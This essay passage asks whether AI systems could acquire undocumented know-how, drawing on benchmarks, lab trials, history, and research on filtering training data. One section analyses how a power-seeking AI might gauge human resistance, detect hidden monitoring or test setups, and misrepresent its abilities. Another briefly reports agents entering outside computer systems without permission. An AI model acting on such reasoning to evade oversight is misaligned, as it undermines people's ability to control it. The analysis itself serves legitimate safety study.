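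In a more recent case, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC owned all the relevant records when it built a factory in Arizona to make advanced chips. In July 2023 its chairman, Mark Liu, told investors that production there would slip from 2024 to 2025 because too few local workers had the specialized skills to install the equipment. TSMC was sending experienced technicians from Taiwan to train them. The company later said the factory had reached volume production at the end of 2024, with about as many usable chips per wafer as its factories in Taiwan.

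Local building unions disputed that skilled workers were scarce, and TSMC had reason to blame the labour market for its delay. Still, the company evidently did not think its manuals were enough. Moving staff worked within a couple of years, which suggests that this kind of know-how is a serious obstacle for an AI in a hurry but a smaller one for an AI that can hire the technicians or watch them work.

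### Is know-how a kind of factual knowledge?

Philosophers disagree about whether this sort of knowledge could in principle consist of facts. Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that knowing how to do something is different from knowing *that* something is true. Consulting facts can itself be done well or badly, so if acting intelligently always meant consulting a fact first, a person would also need to consult a fact about how to consult facts, and so on without end. At some point, the person must be able to act intelligently without consulting a fact first.

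Jason Stanley defends the opposite view in a 2001 paper with Timothy Williamson and in his book *Know How* (2011). On this view, a woman who knows how to ride a bicycle knows a fact about some way of riding, namely that it is a way for her to ride. An obvious objection is that a beginner can watch a cyclist, learn that *this* is a way to ride, and still fall off. Stanley and Williamson reply that the cyclist grasps the fact in a practical way, which is closely connected to being able to act on it. Critics suspect that this "practical way" is just Ryle's know-how renamed.

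Levy qualifies his concession about AIs reading human culture in a note that depends on this dispute. Reading would be enough, he says, only if culture could be reduced to factual knowledge "without significant loss", which Stanley's view would support and Levy rejects. He adds that if part of a culture exists only in what bodies can do, an AI could still acquire it but would need a suitable body.

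The dispute probably matters less to an AI than Levy's note suggests. Even if Stanley is right that know-how is factual, the facts may never have been written down, and reading them may not give anyone a practical grasp of them. If Ryle is right instead, an AI could still gain know-how by practising. Even reading takes skills that nobody has fully spelled out. Collins pointed out that a pupil solving an equation already knows that *x* means the same in chalk as in ink, and that a complete list of such rules would never end. Language models seem to have learned to follow many of these rules from examples, without being given a list.

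Collins wants philosophers to drop the question and start from the idea that knowing something means knowing how to do something. That idea would fit the case of the laser builders, who had a simple test of whether they knew how to build a laser.

### A procedure with fifty steps

A simple calculation shows how much a few missing details can matter, and how much depends on feedback. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that a procedure has 50 steps, and that an AI recovers each one correctly from the records with probability 0.95. The chance that it gets every step right in a single run is

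0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077

or about 7.7%. Records that are right about 95% of the steps therefore lead to failure more than nine times out of ten.

Suppose next that the AI can try again, but learns only at the end of each run whether it worked. On average it will need 1 / 0.077, or about 13 runs, which is 650 steps. If it can instead check each step and repeat any that went wrong, it will need an average of 50 / 0.95, or about 53 steps. Checking each step makes the work about twelve times shorter, even if the records and the AI's intelligence stay the same.

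These figures assume that each attempt at a step has a 95% chance of being right, regardless of earlier attempts. That is reasonable for slips, such as using a little too much grease, but wrong for misunderstandings, because an AI that has misread a diagram will make the same mistake on every run.

On average, 2.5 of the 50 steps would be wrong. Suppose the AI has one alternative for each step, which is right whenever its first reading was wrong, and learns whether it succeeded only at the end of a run. If it knew exactly one step was wrong, it might have to try 50 changes to find it. With two wrong steps there are 1,225 possible pairs, and with three there are 19,600 combinations. An intelligent AI would start with the steps that looked doubtful, so it might need far fewer runs, but no one suspected the laser builders' long wire. If the AI could check every step, it would catch each mistake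 as it happened and need only about 53 steps.

The average of 13 runs applies only if the AI can tell when a run has failed. Burke and Wills felt full after eating nardoo flour, so their meals seemed to be working. If every run of the procedure likewise seems to succeed, the AI will stop after the first one, with a 92% chance of having got something wrong.

Unreliable checks on each step cause a similar problem. Suppose that correct steps always pass, but wrong steps also pass half the time. After any retries, each step the AI accepts has a probability of 0.95 / 0.975, or about 0.974, of being right. The AI would finish in about 51 steps, counting retries, which is slightly sooner than with accurate checks, but the chance that all 50 accepted steps are right would be only about 27%.

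Repeating the test might not reveal the mistake. The Glasgow physicists got the same reading several times in a morning, and it was still too low. They had reason to keep looking because the Moscow team had already reported a higher reading. An AI attempting something nobody had done before would have no such result to compare with its own.

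## How AI systems perform where the records run out

The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues think language models pass on what people have already discovered, and doubt that they can discover anything new. The explorers had the opposite problem, because they could investigate their surroundings but lacked the local know-how. In Gopnik's view, a language model is trained on descriptions of many places like Cooper Creek but would be of little use in one that nobody had described.

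*Imitation versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) draws on two sets of experiments to support its argument. It distinguishes imitation, which spreads knowledge from one person to another, from innovation, which produces new knowledge through contact with the world, and a culture needs both.

In one experiment, people had to choose a coffee lid, a plant pot or a succulent to help them hold a hot cup of coffee without a cardboard sleeve. The lid goes with coffee, but only the pot would help. Children aged three to seven picked the useful object in about 85% of such problems, and adults in about 96%. Language models of the time, including GPT-3.5 and an early Claude, were almost as good as people at saying which objects belong together. But when they had to solve the problems, the models tended to choose the associated object, such as the lid, instead of the useful one.

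The other experiments used a "blicket detector", a virtual machine that lights up and plays music when a player puts certain blocks, called blickets, on it. Sometimes one blicket is enough, and sometimes it takes a combination. Four-year-olds worked out the rule by playing with the machine. The researchers then gave several language models written descriptions of the children's trials and asked which blocks were blickets, and the models did poorly.

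An AI may fail at a new task for at least three reasons: it lacks information, it draws the wrong conclusions from the information it has, or it can't do the physical work. In the blicket experiments, the models had the same observations as the children and no physical work to do, so weak reasoning is the most likely explanation. But the models couldn't choose which combinations of blocks to try, so the experiments tested inference and not exploration. The models are also several generations out of date, and the results are now mainly of historical interest.

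Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues later broadened the idea in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), comparing large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that others have gathered. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants. The models should be most accurate in situations that are common in their training data, and least accurate in rare or new ones. Farrell and colleagues accept that an artificial system could in principle explore the world and revise its beliefs as people do, but they wrote that all such systems were still "very far from these human capacities", and that more data and computing power would not turn large models into agents. In *AI as Social Technology* (May 2026), Farrell and Shalizi still call it a category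 error to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

This view compares large models to libraries. The comparison could remain useful whatever AI systems learn to do, just as a market is a helpful model of many things that are not markets. The view also implies a prediction, which is easier to test. If large models are much like libraries, they should not be able to learn the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it, since a library can't.

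### Games without instructions

The closest test so far of how an AI explores an undocumented setting is probably ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small computer games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. François Chollet, who argued in 2017 that human intelligence lies mostly in civilization, co-founded the foundation. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. The first level is easy enough to teach the basics, and later levels combine what the player should have learned by then.

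The designers tried to make games in which knowledge gained from reading would not help. The games contain no letters or numbers, no recognizable objects such as flowers or keys, and no conventions such as green for "go". A player needs only basic expectations, for example that objects persist, that things can fall or bounce, and that some things act with a purpose.

To check that people could solve the games, the foundation had ten members of the public try each one at a test centre in San Francisco. A typical attempt took about seven minutes. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of the ten completed every level on their first attempt. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each game, not that an average person could solve them all.

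An AI's score depends on how many actions it uses. If a fairly good human player needs *h* actions to complete a level and the AI needs *a*, its score for the level is

(*h* / *a*)²

An AI that uses twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that uses ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the total, so an AI that matched people on the first level of every game and then got stuck would score about 6.7%. In practice, the foundation stops an AI once it has used five times as many actions as a person on a level. The test therefore measures how quickly a system learns, not whether it would eventually solve the level. Speed matters more for a starving explorer, but eventual success might matter more for an AI with plenty of time.

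When the games were released, the best score was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. The next models did no better. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize examined 160 replays and the models' accounts of their reasoning to find out why. The most common problem was that a model noticed what a key did but could not fit this into a theory of the game. In one game, Opus 4.7 knew within six actions how to rotate a container and how to dip it in paint, but it never realized it should combine the two to copy a pattern.

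The models also misidentified the games as familiar ones, such as Tetris and Breakout, and wasted moves on rules that didn't apply. Wills made a similar mistake when he went looking for a nardoo tree. Sometimes early success misled the models. Opus 4.7 cleared the first level of one game in 37 actions using the incorrect theory that a click moved its character straight to the target. The second level required pushing, but the model kept using that theory and never recovered.

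These failures fit Gopnik's description quite well. The models relied on an enormous stock of other people's games when they should have been analyzing the one they were playing.

### From 0.50% to 62.7%, and what 99.9% means

That description soon stopped being accurate. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the same semi-private set of games. ARC Prize reported a second score of 99.9% that day, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The scores differ because of the *harness*, the software that shows the game to the model and passes its moves back.

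Between moves, a model using the standard harness keeps only the notes it has written, like an explorer who forgets everything after each step except what is in his diary. The second harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter harness, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the earlier part of a long game instead of dropping it.

OpenAI had complained about this in July, when its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the score tripled when the model could keep its reasoning and condense its history. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard setup, without company-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. It now publishes scores both with and without such settings.

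To measure progress, we should compare scores from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's launch coverage set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8% without mentioning the change of harness, and gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the proper comparison. Astra's 99.9% seems more informative about whether it can learn an unfamiliar game at all, since the people who took the test could also remember what they had been thinking a moment before. Astra's score with the standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning it was set to do, while its score with the other harness never fell below 96.7%. So its main difficulty in the standard test was probably keeping track of what it had learned.

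Astra also needed little trial and error. With the second harness, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that even a winning AI would need far more exploration than a person, but says this proved true only of brute-force methods. Astra kept notes on objects, rules and plans in a compact shorthand it made up for the game. It cost much more than a person, though, at roughly $475 a game in the standard run (about $26,000 for 55 games), compared with about $13, before bonuses, for each game a human tester attempted.

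One reason for caution is that Astra may have had relevant practice. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that companies had trained earlier models, deliberately or not, on so many puzzles resembling the first two ARC-AGI tests that the models no longer had to adapt much. Gemini 3, for example, used those tests' colour numbering in its reasoning although the prompt had not mentioned it. If OpenAI trained Astra on many games of this sort, the setting was better documented than it looked. The foundation tried to prevent this by making the private games different from the 25 public ones, but it can't control what games a company invents for training.

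*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with the Provider Adapter harness. It also reports that the team Tufa Labs won a separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using an open-source system that can run offline. Competitors built their systems specifically for these games, so their results are weaker evidence of a general ability to explore.

Even with these doubts, the claim that large models can only pass on what people already know is hard to defend. Nobody had written down the rules of the private games for Astra to read, but it worked out most of them. Farrell and colleagues could answer that a system that tests its own theories is no longer the kind of technology they were describing. That may be a fair point about classification, but they would be conceding that the systems companies now build can explore.

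### What the games leave out

ARC Prize says that the games do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. They are also much easier for a newcomer to learn than Cooper Creek was. A wrong move lowers the score, but the player can usually undo it or restart the level. The screen changes immediately after each action, and the player can think for as long as they want before the next one. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, so an unexpected result means the player's theory is wrong. Wills could not reason this way about his weakness, because it had several possible causes, and he got neither quick feedback nor a second attempt.

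The player also knows that the game can be won. The prompt tells the AI that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. The foundation has also removed every game that people couldn't finish. Someone trying to cure a disease or build a new kind of laser has no guarantee that it can be done.

The games also don't contain opponents who learn. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. When ARC Prize let Astra write its own programs, Astra modelled the patrols in code and checked its predictions against what happened. That worked because the patrols follow fixed rules. A human guard might notice someone avoiding him and change his route, much as the customers of Anthropic's office shop kept finding new arguments for a discount.

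These results bear mainly on the fourth premise of the explorer argument, that no single mind could work out the necessary know-how in the time available. They suggest that an AI can work things out quickly when trials need few resources and feedback is fast and accurate. Results are more mixed in other studies, where trials need more resources and feedback is slow or misleading.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

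Practical work can be difficult even when much has been written about it. Language models have outperformed experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, including how to fix experiments that go wrong. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial of whether the models would help beginners in a real laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with language models from mid-2025 or with the internet alone. Independent judges found that 5.2% of those with the models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

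That is about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial gives no sign that the models helped anyone finish. But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The group with the models did slightly better on most of the individual tasks, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

It is also unclear what went wrong. The models may not have known the details that experienced staff learn by hand, which Collins would call somatic knowledge, or they may have known them and explained them badly. Alternatively, the novices may have received good advice but lacked the skill to follow it, or not known what to ask. The trial compared beginners with and without an adviser, so it can't separate these possibilities. It would have needed a third group, such as skilled technicians following the models' instructions, to show whether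 the problem was the advice or the novices' lack of skill. Because the models dated from mid-2025, the result is also weak evidence about later ones.

### Experienced developers and their own code

In a trial that ran from February to June 2025, AI tools made experienced programmers slower. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, puts the slowdown at about 20%. This happened even though software seems well suited to an AI that learns from records, because the work is already text, it takes no manual skill, and a programmer can often test a change within minutes.

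The trial involved 16 developers and 246 tasks from open-source projects that they had worked on for years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer on average when AI was allowed, though the true figure could have been from about 2% to 40%. The developers had expected AI to make them about 24% faster, and even afterwards they thought it had made them about 20% faster. Their impressions were therefore misleading feedback, which would have encouraged them to keep using a tool that slowed them down.

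Unwritten knowledge was one of several explanations METR considered. Developers reported that the AI made little use of what they knew about the code but had not written down. Code shows what a programmer did, but it seldom shows which alternatives she rejected or which odd-looking line prevents a failure that a user encountered years ago. An AI that has read every file in such a project can still lack some of this knowledge, as a newcomer would.

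But this was only one of the factors METR thought probably contributed to the delay. Others were the size of the projects, the unreliability of the AI's suggestions, and the developers' knowledge of their code, which was so good that they had little to gain from help. The trial measured the combined effect on people using AI, so it does not show how much of the delay came from missing knowledge. To find that out, someone would have to write down what the developers knew, give it to the same AI, and run the trial again.

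It also describes tools that are now out of date. In August 2025 METR began a new experiment with more developers and newer tools, but by February 2026 it had concluded that the results were unreliable because more and more developers were refusing to do any of their work without AI and so would not take part. These developers probably gain the most from AI, so their absence makes it look less useful than it is. METR thinks developers in early 2026 were likely faster with AI than those in early 2025, but regards its data as very weak evidence of how much faster.

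The refusals suggest that the tools had improved, but they aren't conclusive, because the developers in the first trial were also sure that AI was helping. If the tools do save time now, it could be because they have become better at inferring what developers leave unwritten, or because developers have become better at explaining it to them.

### Agents attempting research

Research, by definition, seeks answers that are not yet on record, and AI research suits an AI well because most of it happens on computers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested how AI agents perform on such work. They gave the agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet published, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The original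 researchers then graded the results.

The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help, including writing the code and running the experiments. But they made no substantial progress on the actual questions, and the researchers rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

The agents' lack of hands can't explain this, but it is harder to tell whether the cause was weak reasoning or missing knowledge. The agents may have reasoned badly about which experiments would settle the question. Or, as Collins and Thorne might expect, the original researchers may have learned from colleagues which approaches were promising and what would count as an interesting answer. One way to check would be to give the agents a long interview with an expert who did not reveal the answer. The graders, who had already answered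 the questions in their own way, may also have been hard to please, and there were only two cases.

OpenAI's figures partly fit this picture. In September 2026 OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

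That figure leaves out the tasks that failed, so the share of all long tasks that agents finished alone must be even lower. But an intervention could be anything from granting access to a file to pointing out that the whole approach was wrong. The agents lacked standing if people mostly granted access, as with an AI shopkeeper that isn't allowed to make its own payments, and lacked judgement if people mostly corrected their approach.

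Both studies suggest that current agents are much better at carrying out research than at deciding what to research. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Fortune describes this as a system that could set its own questions with less human supervision. If OpenAI succeeds, the gap between the two skills may close quickly. AI systems went from solving almost none of ARC-AGI-3 to solving nearly all of it in about six months, although it is much easier to tell whether a game has been won than whether a research question was worth asking.

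### Changing one thing at a time

The best way to tell the three explanations apart is to give the same model the missing information and change nothing else. If the model then succeeds, the missing information was the problem, but if it still fails, something else is wrong.

*DiG-bench* (2026) uses text games to compare a model's performance when it is given the rules with its performance when it must discover them. A model that loses even with the rules has trouble planning or reasoning, while one that wins only with the rules has trouble finding things out. *DiG-bench* also converts five public ARC-AGI-3 games to text, and in these versions people no longer needed fewer steps than the models, as they had in the originals. Some of the early models' poor scores may therefore have come from difficulty with pictures and space rather than a general inability to explore. But five games are a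 small sample, and some of the original puzzles were too spatial to copy exactly in words.

*ARC-AGI-3* contains a similar comparison for Claude Opus 4.6. Researchers at Duke University built a harness that let the model write code to search its own record of past moves. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without the harness and 97.1% with it, so the model evidently could see the screen and choose the right moves once people had given it a suitable way of working. On another game, it scored 0.0% both with and without the harness, and the comparison doesn't show what would have helped.

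These games can be played without hands, so they can't show how much an AI loses by not having any. In November 2026, the company Artificial Analysis tested nine language models on controlling a simulated humanoid robot. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that each model wrote code to direct the robot, had five practice runs at each task, and then faced rooms it had not seen. All nine could steer the robot through a warehouse full of packages without moving any of them. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, could also play a toy piano.

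Picking things up was much harder. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack, and no laundry reached the washing machine. Every time a model put a box on a shelf, it squeezed the box between the robot's palms without using the fingers. In a separate experiment, the researchers told the models that a dish was fragile, and seven of the nine models still broke it at least once. Missing information can hardly be the reason, since the models had been warned and any of them could presumably have explained why a dish breaks.

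The models may have been bad at planning the movements, or the robot may have been hard to control. A smaller experiment by a group called Robocurve helps separate these explanations. Astra controlled physical robot arms that had to stand three bottles upright. With the original control software, it succeeded in five attempts out of ten, and a typical attempt took 16.6 minutes. The group then added tools that let Astra adjust the speed of the arms and send several commands at once. The same model succeeded in all ten attempts, typically in four minutes. For this task at least, much of the difficulty came from the control software, and people could reduce it without making the model more intelligent.

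## Knowledge that people withhold or falsify

Nobody in the robot and game experiments was trying to make the AI believe something false, and nobody was trying to deceive Wills at Cooper Creek. He misjudged nardoo flour, but the plant's chemistry would have stayed the same through any test he devised. If he had fed washed flour to one man and unwashed flour to another, whatever he learned would still have been true the next day. A human opponent, however, can notice the test and change what the inquirer sees.

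### Coronado's march to Quivira

Francisco Vázquez de Coronado led a Spanish expedition north from Mexico in 1540 to look for rich cities. A friar, Marcos de Niza, had reported seeing a city larger than Mexico City, but the expedition found only villages, and Coronado sent the friar back in disgrace. Historians still disagree about how truthful Marcos was.

A captive at the pueblo of Pecos, in present-day New Mexico, then told the Spaniards about Quivira, a country supposedly full of gold, silver and fine cloth. The captive, a man from the plains whom the Spaniards called El Turco, said that people at Pecos had taken a gold bracelet from him. When two leaders there denied knowing anything about it, a Spanish captain accused them of lying and chained them and El Turco. That winter the expedition also fought the pueblos along the Rio Grande and killed hundreds of people. By the spring of 1541,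 many people in the region had good reason to want the Spaniards gone.

El Turco guided them out onto the plains. After months of travel, Coronado reached Quivira, in what is now central Kansas, and found Wichita villages but no gold. Before the Spaniards killed him, El Turco confessed, according to a Spanish chronicler, that the people of Pecos had asked him to get the army lost on the plains so that hunger would leave any survivors too weak to fight.

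This confession is open to doubt because El Turco made it as a prisoner, and we know of it only from Spaniards, who had marched a long way for nothing and needed someone to blame. He may just have wanted to get closer to home. The Spaniards also talked with him partly in signs, and may have seen in them what they hoped to see. The march shows that a well-armed force can go badly wrong by relying on a guide, but it is weaker evidence that the guide plotted to destroy the force.

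Bayes' rule, which Griffiths used to describe how a community learns, also shows why thinking harder about El Turco's story would not have helped. Suppose Coronado first thought there was a 10% chance that Quivira was rich. If a guide who is right nine times out of ten then told him about the gold, he should have raised his estimate to 50%. But if the guide would have described gold whether or not there was any, Coronado's estimate should have stayed at 10%, however cleverly he analysed the description.

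A second witness could help. Another guide, Ysopete, contradicted El Turco, and people the Spaniards met on the plains said the houses in Quivira were made of straw. Coronado eventually believed them. An AI could compare far more witnesses than he could, which would be an advantage as long as the witnesses had not agreed on a story beforehand.

### Keys, recipes and intentions

How easily an AI could learn a secret depends on what kind of secret it is. Random secrets are the hardest to work out. A cryptographic key, for example, is a number that a computer picks at random to lock data. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A machine that tried a billion billion keys every second would need about five trillion years to try half of them. If the choice was truly random and the encryption method has no flaw, greater intelligence doesn't shorten the search, because nothing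 else depends on which number the computer picked.

However, people and programs have to store and use keys, and they make mistakes. Someone who wants a key is more likely to find a copy, or persuade a person who has it, than to guess it. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that their AI agents had entered outside computer systems without permission.

A secret manufacturing process is different, because it works for reasons that anyone can investigate, even if the company hides its recipe. Rivals can therefore rediscover many trade secrets, as some laboratories did with the TEA laser. Some state secrets, such as weapon designs, can also be rediscovered. Others, such as a spy's name, can't be worked out from physics, so someone has to observe them or be told.

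Intentions are easier to guess than keys, because people leave evidence of them in what they buy, what they say to friends and what they did last time. But someone who knows that an AI is watching can plant misleading evidence. She can also change her mind after the AI correctly guesses her plan, perhaps because of something the AI did based on that guess. And sometimes she hasn't decided yet, so there is no plan to discover.

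### Why states misrepresent what they know

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explains why two rivals may keep secrets from each other even when this harms both. He starts by asking why rational states fight at all. War destroys lives and wealth, so they should prefer a settlement that reflects the likely result of a war.

The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* illustrates this with two imaginary countries, Strongland and Weakville. Strongland has an 80% chance of winning a war between them. Suppose also that the matter in dispute is worth 100 and that fighting would cost each side 10 (these last figures are invented). Strongland can then expect 80 − 10 = 70 from a war, and Weakville 20 − 10 = 10. Any division that gives Strongland between 70 and 90 leaves both better off than fighting. In general, if *p* is Strongland's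 chance of winning and *a* and *b* are the two sides' costs as shares of the prize, both prefer a settlement that gives Strongland a share *x* where

*p* − *a* < *x* < *p* + *b*

Fearon finds two mechanisms that can stop rational states from reaching such a settlement. The first is that states have private information about their capabilities and their resolve (how much they are willing to suffer), and have an incentive to misrepresent both. Suppose Weakville has secretly built defences that cut Strongland's chance of winning to 50%. Weakville now expects 40 from a war and will refuse anything less. Strongland still believes a war would bring it 70, so it will concede at most 30, and the two fight.

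Weakville could announce its defences. But it would have the same reason to announce them if they didn't exist, so Strongland would have little reason to believe it. Showing Strongland's generals the defences would be more convincing, but the generals might also learn how to get past them.

The second mechanism is a commitment problem. Even if both sides know all the relevant facts, they may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain, for instance because one will soon be strong enough to break it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that both mechanisms, especially this one, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

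Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. In his view, the outbreak of war is partly random, so explaining a particular war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. If he is right, a very good analyst could estimate the chance that a crisis will end in war but could not reliably predict which ones will.

### How people would respond to an AI

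An AI seeking power would have to estimate whether people would resist, how quickly, and how much they would give up to stop it. Fearon's argument suggests that the AI could not just take their word for any of this. A government hoping to deter the AI might exaggerate its willingness to shut down data centres, which would lead the AI to overestimate the opposition. The government might also hide a monitoring system so that the AI didn't learn to avoid it, which would lead the AI to underestimate the opposition.

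The AI would also find it hard to experiment. A player in ARC-AGI-3 can restart a level after a mistake, but a failed bid for power would warn people, who would then behave differently. Even a successful small test might mislead the AI, because developers place models in invented situations to see what they will do, and an unguarded system might be part of one.

Developers could make such traps harder to recognize by controlling what a model reads. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, suggest removing from training data any text about how developers test and monitor models. They propose this as a research direction and have not tested it.

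These problems don't necessarily favour people. An AI would have private information about its own abilities and aims, and might have reason to misrepresent them. People could underestimate it and leave it unguarded, or overestimate it and start a fight they might have avoided. Fearon's model treats each state as a single decision-maker, but "people" would include many governments, companies and individuals. Their reactions would be harder to predict than one government's, but also harder to coordinate.

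Poker programs have beaten leading professionals, even though the players conceal their cards and bluff. A good program can win without seeing an opponent's cards, because it uses a strategy that does well on average against whatever the opponent might have. Similarly, an AI might choose plans that would work whatever people intended. But a poker program is given the deck and the rules and can practise on millions of hands, whereas an AI would have no list of everything a frightened government might do.

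### Keeping knowledge out of the training data

People could also try to stop a model from ever learning a dangerous subject. To test this, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text with material related to biological threats removed. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and learned from 550 billion tokens.

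The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, a little over 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A less strict version passed some of the flagged documents to a second program, which judged whether they were about the subject. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models with multiple-choice questions on harmless facts that tend to go along with dangerous knowledge. They first had to fix the test, because always picking the longest answer scored 46%. The filtered models did no better than chance on a version in which models could not compare the possible answers. Filtering did not seem to hurt their performance on unrelated subjects.

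Anyone who downloads a model can train it further, so the more important question was whether the effect of filtering would last. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, generally fail within a few hundred steps of further training. The effect of filtering lasted through 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues admit that this is not much computing, and that someone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands more. They think gathering good text might be the greater obstacle, since the questions and documents they used cost more than $200,000 to produce.

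Filtering was much less effective when the prompt contained the missing information. The models answered 1,000 new questions, first unaided and then with a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well with the passage because they lacked the facts but could use them when the prompt supplied them, like Burke with a willing teacher beside him. A separate safeguard, which disrupts how a model processes text on the forbidden subject, prevented the models from using the passage in this way. But no combination of defences withstood further training and a helpful passage together.

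O'Brien and colleagues also tried falsifying the knowledge. They had another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rewrite scientific documents to contain errors, subtle in one version and drastic in another, and mixed these into the training data. This didn't work. The false documents made the models slightly slower to learn the subject later, but often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that the documents were too disconnected to create a coherent false belief, and taught the models enough about biology to guess better. El Turco needed only one consistent story, but deceiving a model trained on much of the internet would take thousands of false documents that agreed with one another and with the true ones around them.

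Researchers have since looked for stronger filters. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and removed individual tokens, whereas O'Brien and colleagues had removed whole documents. Stray phrases can matter. For example, the early language model GPT-2 learned some French from the few French phrases in its English training text. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered one trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. When whole documents were removed instead, the fraction was about 1/30.

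In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (November 2026) reported a less encouraging figure for filtering alone. Their filtered model of about one billion parameters caught up with an unfiltered one after only 100,000 tokens of medical text, roughly the length of a novel. When they also repeatedly pushed the model to predict medical text badly during its original training, it needed about two million tokens. The gap between their figure for filtering and the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* is less surprising given that the two experiments measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a small model predicted medical articles, and it probably takes far less reading to learn how doctors write than to learn specialized facts.

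All these models are tiny by current standards, and it isn't clear what would happen with a superhuman one. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, but they warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few samples the filter missed, or from examples it found with a search tool.

An AI might also work out what a filter had removed from its training data. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers trained a model on the distances between an unnamed city and various known ones, and the model inferred that the city was Paris. *UnUnlearning* (2024) argues more generally that a model may be able to reconstruct forbidden knowledge it has never seen from other things it has learned. Filtered knowledge is therefore more like a trade secret than a cryptographic key, because it may be possible to work out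 from the facts that remain.

### Export controls on chipmaking machines

Governments have tried something similar on a much larger scale with the machines that make advanced computer chips. The most advanced machines print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML is their only commercial manufacturer. In 2018 the United States began pressing the Netherlands to block their sale to China, and in 2022 it introduced sweeping controls of its own on chipmaking equipment. China has money, engineers and a strong motive to catch up, so the controls are a fair test of how long countries can keep know-how from a capable rival.

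So far they have held it back for about eight years. Chinese chipmakers still rely on older deep-ultraviolet machines and must print some layers several times to get fine detail. Most of their advanced production is at around 7 nanometres, according to The Korea Herald's *Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*, while Samsung and TSMC are moving towards 2 nanometres. Even the older machines are hard for China to replace. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese lithography at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130.

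Jacobs, in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, relays a Reuters report that a team in Shenzhen completed an EUV prototype in early 2025. It produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The official target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

Outside experts are more doubtful. In October 2026 a Chinese startup, Langdao Silex, unveiled a prototype EUV light source and promised a commercial product within three to five years, but the prototype's reported performance is far below what chipmakers need. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reports that experts doubt China can develop a viable machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, told The Korea Herald, "This is not a technology you can brute-force your way into." Even ASML took decades,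 working with specialist suppliers such as Carl Zeiss, whose mirrors take months to make and align.

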